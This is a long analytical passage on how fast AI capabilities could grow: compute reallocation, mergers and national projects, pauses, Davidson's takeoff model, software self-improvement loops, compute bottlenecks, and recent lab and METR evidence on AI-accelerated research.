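A lab that splits its chips evenly between research and serving customers could raise its research computing 1.9-fold by suddenly moving 95% of its chips into research. That increase equals 0.4 years of growth at g = 5. The lab can do this only once, and it would have to cut off nearly all of its customers and give up most of its sales. A company with commitments like Anthropic's could hardly afford that for long.

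Such a move would barely show in the long-run trend of the world frontier. But it could matter a good deal in a close race, because 0.4 years is nearly five months and a leading lab may be only a few months ahead of its rivals.

A lab could also move chips from its experiments to its final training run, the one that produces a named model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that before this run, the lab tries out ideas at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. If the final run normally gets a tenth of a lab's chips, giving it 95% would be a 9.5-fold increase, equal to 1.4 years of growth.

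A lab would probably gain less than that, because it needs experiments to learn how to use a large run well, and its chips may be spread across too many sites. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies that lacked the computing power to enlarge their training runs while also running experiments and serving customers. They also had too little computing power at any one site to do a very large run efficiently.

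### Mergers and national projects

Labs already get chips from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Its computing power is equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for measuring AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of a million or more H100s at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 added at most about 30% to Anthropic's computing power, equal to two months of growth.

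Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most computing power probably used less than half between them. If all five merged, the new lab would have at most five times as much computing power as OpenAI had, equal to one year of growth. If OpenAI got every AI chip in the world, it would have seven to ten times as much, equal to 1.2 to 1.4 years of growth. Even if it also raised the share of its computing power used for the final training run from 10% to 95%, the total gain would equal less than three years of growth.

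A government could build new data centres as well as pool old ones. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a United States national project started in mid-2025 could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the largest run known when the paper was written, and 10,000 times the one that produced GPT-4.

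Berg and Ho estimate this figure in two ways. The first is based on the Apollo programme, which at its peak cost about 0.8% of American output. The same share today would be $244 billion a year. They assume that the project spends that much for three years, with 80% going on hardware, and that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. Running the chips for 100 days at 40% of their top speed would then give about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The second method extends the trend in Nvidia's American sales and assumes that the project gets most of the hardware, equivalent to some 27 million H100s, which gives 3 × 10^29 operations.

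The project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think this is feasible, because American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government has legal powers to give the project priority.

At g = 5, a 500-fold increase equals 3.9 years of ordinary growth. The project would take two and a half years, so it would finish about 1.4 years ahead of the trend. If ordinary growth is fourfold a year, the lead is two years, which is Berg and Ho's figure. They also estimate that pooling existing chips, with no extra building, would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five. That equals about a year of growth by both their estimate and the formula.

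These are fairly modest leads for such a large effort, and the estimate is optimistic in several ways. Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support. They note that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might both prompt such a project and cut off its supplies. Very large runs also need trial runs first, which take time however many chips are available.

Private spending has since overtaken the $244 billion budget that Berg and Ho imagined. The four largest data-centre operators alone plan to spend about three times that amount in 2026. A new Apollo programme for AI would therefore add less than it would have in 2025, and the government's main advantage would be its power to pool chips and speed up construction.

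Secrecy could make the jump look larger than it was. If the project absorbed the leading labs and published nothing until the end, outsiders would see the whole 500-fold increase at once, equal to nearly four years of growth.

### Starting again after a pause

If labs agreed to stop training larger systems for a year, chip factories might carry on as before. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If it tripled again during the pause, the first training run afterward could be three times as large as the last one before the pause, which equals 0.7 years of growth at the usual pace.

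The new system would be clearly better than its predecessor but still below the old trend, because a year's pause would add only as much computing power as 0.7 years of growth at the old rate. A restart would put the frontier above its old trend only if the stock of chips grew faster during the pause than training runs had grown before it, or if the labs then devoted a much larger share of their chips to training. A two-week pause, like OpenAI's partial one in the summer of 2026, would add about 4% more computing power, or ten days' growth at the old rate.

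A better reason to worry about restarting training after a pause is that labs could go through several levels of ability in quick succession, leaving people less time to study the systems in between. How much this matters depends on whether companies would keep buying chips they couldn't use for training. They might if sales to customers kept growing. If the pause frightened investors, the overhang of computing power could be quite small.

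### A new method on existing chips

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a case in which there is enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has the software. When somebody writes the software, they can divert the hardware to it, and many more powerful systems quickly follow the first.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examine a common forecasting argument that human-level AI will arrive before 2060 because, once hardware is cheap enough, the software should follow within two decades. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, concludes that an early takeoff is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one. If software is the missing part, hardware keeps getting cheaper while people look for it, so a later breakthrough would have more computing power available.

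Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years, according to Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. At that rate, if the discovery behind a new AI came twenty years later, the same budget could run about 256 times as many copies of that AI on its first day.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, revives the old scenario in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within weeks or months, using very little computing power. He argues that the brain's basic learning method must be fairly simple because the genome is small, and notes that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has more or less the same structure throughout. Like Yudkowsky, he cites the short evolutionary step from chimpanzees to people, and he adds that people went on to invent farming, science and rockets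 without any further change in the brain's design. He concludes that there is a simple and very powerful way of learning that nobody has yet worked out.

One critic replied that a human brain is useless without five to fifteen years of training, during which it learns from other people, so a correct copy of the brain's method might achieve nothing for a long time. Byrnes answered that children who grow up without a grammatical language will invent one together, as deaf children did in Nicaragua. He also thinks a programmer could easily provide a good enough training environment, perhaps a simple virtual world and access to the internet. This is a reasonable answer about whether such an AI could learn, but it doesn't establish how much computing the learning would take, and the size of the overhang depends on that.

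The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. If an AI as capable as a skilled person needed one H100 to run, those chips could run 20 million copies of it. If each copy needed a thousand H100s, the same chips could run 20,000 copies, which is still more than enough to change AI research.

The conversion formula is of little use here because it relies on a link between computing power and ability that a new method breaks. If the method did with one chip what the old one did with a million, the gain would equal 8.6 years of growth at g = 5, without anyone buying or moving a chip. A small team might make such a discovery, and the chips others have already bought would make its effects larger.

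It is much less certain that such a method exists. Davidson finds the specific arguments for a sudden jump unconvincing, but tentatively gives a 6% chance to a jump of more than ten years' progress around the human level. In Liron and Byrnes's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes says he expects today's approach to plateau. Language models have kept improving quickly since then, which weakens his forecast but doesn't show whether a far more efficient method is possible.

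### How heavy spending uses up the room

Money spent on AI today may leave less room for a sudden increase later. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model shows how this works. It measures progress by "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Effective compute in the largest training run can grow because software improves, a dollar buys more computing, or someone spends more on the run.

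Davidson then splits the spending into the world's total spending on AI chips and the share of those chips that goes into the largest training run. He guessed that the total could double only every three years or so, because new chip factories take years to build. The share could triple every year until it reached a ceiling. In 2023 he thought the share could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and he expected that factor to fall to between 10 and 100 by 2030. In a simple version of his model, effective compute grows about fivefold a year while the share is rising, and about two and a half times a year after the share reaches its ceiling.

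The length of the takeoff also depends on how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from ten to a hundred million times was plausible. In the simple model, with no help from AI in research, closing a 10,000-fold gap would take about eight years. A hundredfold gap would take two or three years, because using a larger share of the world's chips can provide much of the increase.

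The full model adds further delays, which lengthen the takeoff to about twelve years, and then adds AI's own contribution to research and the economy, which cuts it to about five. Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with different assumptions. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a tenth of takeoffs shorter than 0.8 years and another tenth longer than 12.5.

Most of the takeoffs shorter than a year had a small gap and plenty of room to raise the share of chips used in the largest training run. If labs have already used up that room when the takeoff begins, a very fast takeoff can't happen this way. Heavy spending now could therefore make the takeoff slower, even though it would start sooner.

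*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* reaches the opposite conclusion. In that model, a takeoff begins when money, hardware and software together reach a fixed level. If companies spend more, they reach this level sooner and with less advanced software, leaving more software improvements for AI researchers to find quickly. A bigger training run also needs a bigger computer, which can run more AI researchers after training. The model assumes that a hundred times the investment allows ten times as many AI researchers, who together do about three times as much research.

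When spending rises three times as fast before the takeoff, the model's top speed rises from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year. Neither number is believable as a forecast, and the author chose several inputs arbitrarily, so only the direction of the change is informative. One commenter objected that the model treats the room for extra spending as fixed, when it grows as factories make more chips. If so, holding back spending today would allow a larger sudden increase later.

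Both effects seem real to some degree. Early spending makes a sudden increase in chips less likely, but it may leave more progress for AI to make by improving software. Which matters more depends largely on how far software can improve without extra chips, and neither model establishes that.

Since 2023, AI spending has grown much faster than Davidson expected. His model assumes that investors "wake up" to how valuable AI will be on a single date, around 2034. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* already called that far too late, and added that a real wake-up would be gradual. Given today's spending, most of it has surely happened. The model's general approach has held up better than the date. A later reviewer of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* still called Davidson's the best available model of takeoff, and regretted that nobody had improved on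 it.

The labs also have less and less room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has been increasing its computing power about fourfold a year, while the world's total has tripled each year. In Epoch AI's example, if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's chips and both grew at OpenAI's pace, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips. To keep up fourfold growth, AI companies would have to more than double their capital spending every year from around $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI is already speeding up the whole economy.

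### How fast money turns into chips

The boom that followed ChatGPT is the closest thing to a real test of a sudden rise in spending. Nvidia's sales of AI chips more than quadrupled in 2023. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index began to rise faster in the spring of 2024, but it made no single enormous jump. Labs had also started using new training methods, so the faster rise can't be credited to chips alone.

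Part of the delay comes from construction. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months, when sixteen months would normally be very impressive. Power stations take longer to build, with past experience suggesting about five years for one of more than three gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, written in 2024, found that a company willing to pay for new power stations would have to plan three to five years ahead. It also named two bottlenecks in chip production, the fast memory that sits beside each processor and the specialised packaging that joins the parts.

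Extra money therefore pushes up prices before it produces many more chips. The cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. There is also little idle capacity to buy. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the amount of text the world's chips can process for AI users is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. A lab that wants far more chips this month has to take them from current users.

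The supply of AI computing power is still growing extremely fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The record for the largest single site is growing faster, doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Larger sites make it easier to carry out a huge training run in one place.

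The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow for a different reason: each increase in computing power will bring smaller gains. In *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he predicts an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards. Much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ord thought labs could increase this about tenfold before it used as much computing as the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and perhaps tenfold again after that. After those increases, he thinks, more computing might matter about half as much as it used to, though he allows that someone may find a new way to use it.

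If Ord is right, the formula still gives the same number of years for a given increase in chips, but each of those years brings less improvement. If the supply of chips slows instead, a sudden increase is worth more years, because ordinary growth would take longer to match it:

| Ordinary growth in computing power per year | Value of a tenfold increase | Increase needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|
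| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 9.8 million-fold |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 59,000-fold |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 1,024-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 58-fold |

A national project or a merger would therefore stand out much more in a slow decade than it would today. But if growth slows because a few labs already use most of the world's chips, pooling those chips can't produce a tenfold increase. If two labs with 40% of the chips each merged, they would have only twice the computing power either had alone, equal to 1.7 years of ordinary growth if that had slowed to 1.5-fold a year.

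## Whether the cost of computing limits self-improvement

Mergers and national projects can give a lab more chips, but AI that improves its own software could get more work out of the chips the lab already has. If it did this fast enough, progress would speed up without new data centres, and the cost of computing would do little to slow a takeoff. Otherwise, labs would still have to wait for money, factories and power stations before each large advance.

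### How the software loop works

The software feedback loop has four steps:

1. A lab uses its AI to do AI research, such as writing code, planning experiments and interpreting the results.
2. This research finds better software, for example a training method that reaches the same ability with half the computing, or a cheaper way to run a finished model.
3. The lab applies the improvement, so the same chips can now run more AI researchers, or better ones.
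4. The larger or better workforce looks for the next improvement.

Once AI does AI research, each improvement to the software also adds to the research workforce, which doesn't happen when people do the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large that workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of people that frontier labs employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's models,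 and that OpenAI would use all its computing power for research, leaving none for customers.

AI could also speed itself up by designing better chips or improving how factories make them. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described this loop in 1985. If AI took over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed took two years, it would then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells this example and explains why it is impractical. Each new generation of chips has needed more labour and capital than the last, and there is a limit to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation. He thinks developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while a better way of training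 a model takes months. So a hardware loop would still depend heavily on capital, though a software loop might not.

### The standard model

Most recent models of the software loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology advances. Ord writes it like this:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is software efficiency, or how much useful AI work a lab gets from a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises.
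- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

When AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Putting L = C × A into the equation gives:

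dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves, so each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If the two are equal, growth is steady. If λ is smaller, the software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer.

Capital enters this formula only through C. More chips make progress faster at every stage, but whether progress speeds up or slows down over time depends only on λ and β.

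Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, while Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is how many times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but they are otherwise different, so an r of 1.2 means different things in the two papers.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. Tripling the chips makes every doubling 3^0.6, or 1.9, times faster. The table compares this case with one where λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6. In both, the first doubling takes six months with the original number of chips. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

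| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Chan and colleagues' r | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Time for ten doublings | 35 months | 121 months |
| Time for ten doublings with three times the chips | 18 months | 78 months |

A lab with a strong software loop and few chips therefore gets there well before a lab with a weak loop and many chips. But this comparison holds each lab's number of chips fixed. If the lab in the right-hand column doubled its research computing every year, its progress would stop slowing and settle at a fourfold gain in efficiency per year. When the software loop is weak, the long-run pace of AI improvement depends on how fast labs can keep buying chips.

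Even the fast case would be a fast continuous takeoff, with no jump.

Ord points out that this models an explosion in labour rather than intelligence, because A measures how cheaply AI works, not how clever it is. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent. That seems right for research labour, but the model also leaves out some things that could hold progress back.

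### How quickly good ideas run out

Researchers can only estimate λ and β from historical data. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this for three areas of AI research, and their central estimates of λ/β were between 1.2 and 1.9. All three are above 1, so on these figures a fully automated loop would speed up.

Chan and colleagues use the estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They start from today's pace, at which software improvements alone double the efficiency of training roughly every four and a half months. After eight or nine doublings, which would take about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast, and progress that now takes a year would take five weeks.

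The average value of λ is above 1, which is strange because under the usual theory it can't be. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, which makes little difference to the conclusion.

The statistical uncertainty matters much more. The 90% ranges for the three areas start at 0.73, 0.38 and 1.07, and all end above 2. In the first two areas, the data are therefore compatible with both a loop that speeds up and one that gradually dies out.

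The estimates may also be biased. Software and computing power improved together during the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, so some gains that look like better software may have come from more chips. That would make the estimates too high for a loop that has to work on a fixed number of chips. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in each area, which is a rough guide to who did the useful work. Economists have tested these equations on industries where technology improves by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether the equations work for millions of AI researchers.

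### Whether experiments need more chips

Taken literally, the standard model implies that if a lab replaced its human researchers with a thousand times as many equally good AIs, and λ were 0.6, its software would improve 63 times faster from the first day. That is hard to believe. An obvious omission from the model is that researchers also need chips to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how far labour can replace computing in AI research. Very good researchers might be able to learn what they need from small, carefully chosen experiments. Or every promising idea might eventually need a test at close to full scale, leaving extra researchers waiting for computing time. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Labour can largely replace computing if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below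 1, a fixed number of chips caps research output however many AIs a lab runs.

If there is such a ceiling, the loop speeds up only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves (β below zero). Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the labs bought so much of it that wages fell as a share of their spending. You'd expect this if computing can replace researchers, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58.

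The second version of the model counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs instead of raw computing power. Training runs grew so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the labs still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as you'd expect if they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which more researchers without more experiments would add nothing.

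The same spending records therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to grow with the frontier. The version that considers experiments near the frontier seems closer to the real dispute, but its data are worse. There are only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant over the whole decade, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

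The ratio itself is in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter only if the ratio changed over the ten years, but it could easily have changed.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They note that researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and that more capable AI researchers might do this better. But small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales.

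OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, provides some indirect evidence. The company asked researchers what they would give up to keep access for three months to their best coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. They seem to value a share of their computing power somewhat more than the same share of their colleagues. This fits the idea that computing power is already scarce, but it doesn't show what would happen if research labour became a thousand times more plentiful.

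A shortage of chips could hold the loop back in another way, because some software improvements help a great deal in large training runs but hardly at all in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model where AI capability equals training computing multiplied by the smaller of software efficiency and training computing. If training computing is 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising efficiency further to 1,000 adds nothing until the lab buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found this kind of improvement because they expected training runs to keep growing. If chips stopped getting more plentiful, researchers might look for methods that work well without larger runs.

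### The parts AI can't do

Research also includes tasks that AI might not be able to do for a while. Suppose a project takes ten months, and one month of the work needs a human. Even if AI does the rest instantly, the project still takes a month, so research can't become more than ten times as fast, however many copies of the AI are running. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

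Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for a similar reason. If two processes each use half the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them, it can cut the total by at most half. Progress would be quick for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process too. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its top speed can become at most twice as fast.

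These limits may not last. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which, if automation advances fast enough, research on software and hardware speeds up without limit even though some tasks are hard to automate. No one has good data on which research tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow the rest.

### How long one round takes

In the standard model, a loop with λ larger than β reaches infinite efficiency in a finite time, which is about 46 months in the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to do this. The usual view is that the model must become inaccurate before then, perhaps after correctly describing a very large rise in efficiency.

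Ord's own argument is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI research happens in rounds. An AI helps to build its successor, somebody trains and tests it, and only then can the successor begin its own work. He calls the length of a round the generation time. Efficiency can reach infinity by a fixed date only if two things are true:

- The rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.
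- The gains, added together over all the rounds, have no upper limit.

If the first round of self-improvement takes six months, the second three, the third one and a half, and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into a year, and even a fixed gain per round is enough for efficiency to grow without limit in that time. But if every round takes at least a day, there are at most 365 rounds in a year, and efficiency stays finite no matter how much each round adds. Ord concludes that infinite efficiency in a finite time is much harder to achieve than one would expect from the standard model.

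This is a strong mathematical result, but it offers limited practical reassurance. Chan and colleagues say that training runs can currently take three months or more. Suppose a lab cut a whole round to a minimum of one month, and each round doubled the efficiency of its software. Efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold in a year, compared with about sixfold at today's pace. Ord himself warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even if AI made it ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant. Each year would bring a decade of progress at today's pace, and a lead of a few months could mean a much larger gap between labs than it does now.

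More chips can shorten a training run, up to a point, so capital may also affect how long each round of self-improvement takes. Labs could avoid full retraining by repeatedly improving the same model, or reach the same ability sooner with a more efficient training method. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go.

Ord thinks the most likely explosion would begin with progress at today's human pace. It would accelerate as AI took over the research and rounds of improvement got shorter, then grow at a much higher but steady rate once they could get no shorter, and finally level off. He warns that measurements over a limited period can't prove or rule out runaway growth, which depends on how the self-improvement loop behaves later.

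### How close the labs are

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out whether the loop can already sustain itself. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the numbers of people and chips stopped growing. Their calculation uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and goes roughly like this:

1. Doubling software efficiency raises the score of the best model by about 4.5 points.
2. From past trends, they take the returns to research effort to be about 1.
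3. The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points makes research about twice as productive, which works out at roughly 15% for each point.

They compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the evidence that AI helped programmers at all was inconclusive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. On these numbers the loop wasn't yet self-sustaining, though the gain per point has probably been rising.

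The result is very sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples every year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold. If efficiency grows tenfold while research effort still triples each year, the returns to research effort would be about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold would then fall to about 7%, and Anthropic would already have passed it. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would come to about 4% a point, which is below either threshold.

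In their fuller model, better AI earns more money, which pays for chips and data that make the AI better still. Progress could therefore speed up even if the software loop were too weak on its own. But the financial loop is slower, and investors, data-centre builders or local residents could interrupt it. Opposition from residents stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

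The labs also publish figures on how much of their research AI does. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. They completed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the improvement may come from staff learning which tasks to give the agents, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial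 ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) points out.

At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. The share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months before July, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Even a self-improvement loop that runs on existing chips has to take them from other uses.

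People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. Some researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Several researchers thought the agents still lacked a sense of which ideas are worth trying.

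Anthropic's test of taste in AI safety research also suggests that models may lack it. Zvi reports that, with a shortcut removed from the test, scores have fallen over time and some models now do worse than chance. He adds that the "right" answers may partly be matters of opinion, so this is weak evidence. If taste turns out to be the part of research that AI can't do, it could limit self-improvement for some time.

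### METR's report on Anthropic

The most direct evidence that the self-improvement loop is already speeding up progress comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and published its report on 5 November 2026. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The result depends partly on unreleased models, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the change is much less clear from public models alone.

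*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though METR says this number is very uncertain. Most of the help came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. METR also looked for shortages of ideas, computing or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months and found no evidence of serious ones. It wasn't confident about this, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

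Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls. Those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, a real doubling would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points above the older one. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and with good reason. People answered them quickly, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast.

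The main finding also calls for caution. METR says the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also had METR remove most of the evidence METR had found most useful, because the company thought it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to.

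AI progress can also accelerate for other reasons. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Reasoning models probably don't explain METR's result, because METR's earlier period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes their first year.

The report leaves open whether the self-improvement loop could work without new capital. METR is confident that growth in Anthropic's training compute didn't accelerate, but that compute did keep growing, and the company's computing bill had almost quadrupled in a year. Because the lab was adding chips very quickly when its progress doubled in speed, nobody knows how much of the speed-up would have remained if the number of chips had stayed the same.

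Many forecasters nevertheless changed their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now includes an intelligence explosion in 2027, and that Christiano sees a material risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz considers the danger real but thinks people have overreacted, partly because they had ignored earlier signs.

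Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the main argument on the other side. Forecasters often extend METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and conclude that AI will soon do projects that take people years. Naam looks instead at the tasks that OpenAI and Google give their agents. Real work is messier than a test, and he finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than these forecasts imply. This is a good argument against using a chart to predict the date of a takeoff, but a weaker one against METR's new report, because tests of AI working alone miss what people and AI can do together. METR made the same point about its own study in July, which compared the cost of using agents and humans to speed up the training of a small language model, according to The Decoder's *METR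 introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

OpenAI's overall results are also less dramatic than Anthropic's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier progress on OpenAI's internal version of the Capabilities Index has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, not twice as fast. The two labs use different versions of the index and different periods, which may explain some of the gap.

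Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct way to measure how much research progress depends on computing. A lab could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and see which makes more difference. Since this would be expensive, they propose using AI labour in place of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

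## How the number of leading labs affects speed

Frontier AI costs so much that only a few labs can build it, and this concentration has opposing effects on the pace of progress. Research can go faster because each lab has more chips and good researchers than it would if many labs shared them, and fewer teams waste time rediscovering what a rival already knows. But each lab also has fewer rivals to worry about, so it may be less keen to go fast, and a handful of companies can agree to slow down more easily than dozens could.

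### What labs gain by pooling

Suppose three equal labs each find six useful improvements a year, and four of the six are the same at every lab. Together the labs find ten different improvements, but each can use only its own six. If they merged, the new lab would have all ten. If it also avoided duplicate work, it might find up to eighteen.

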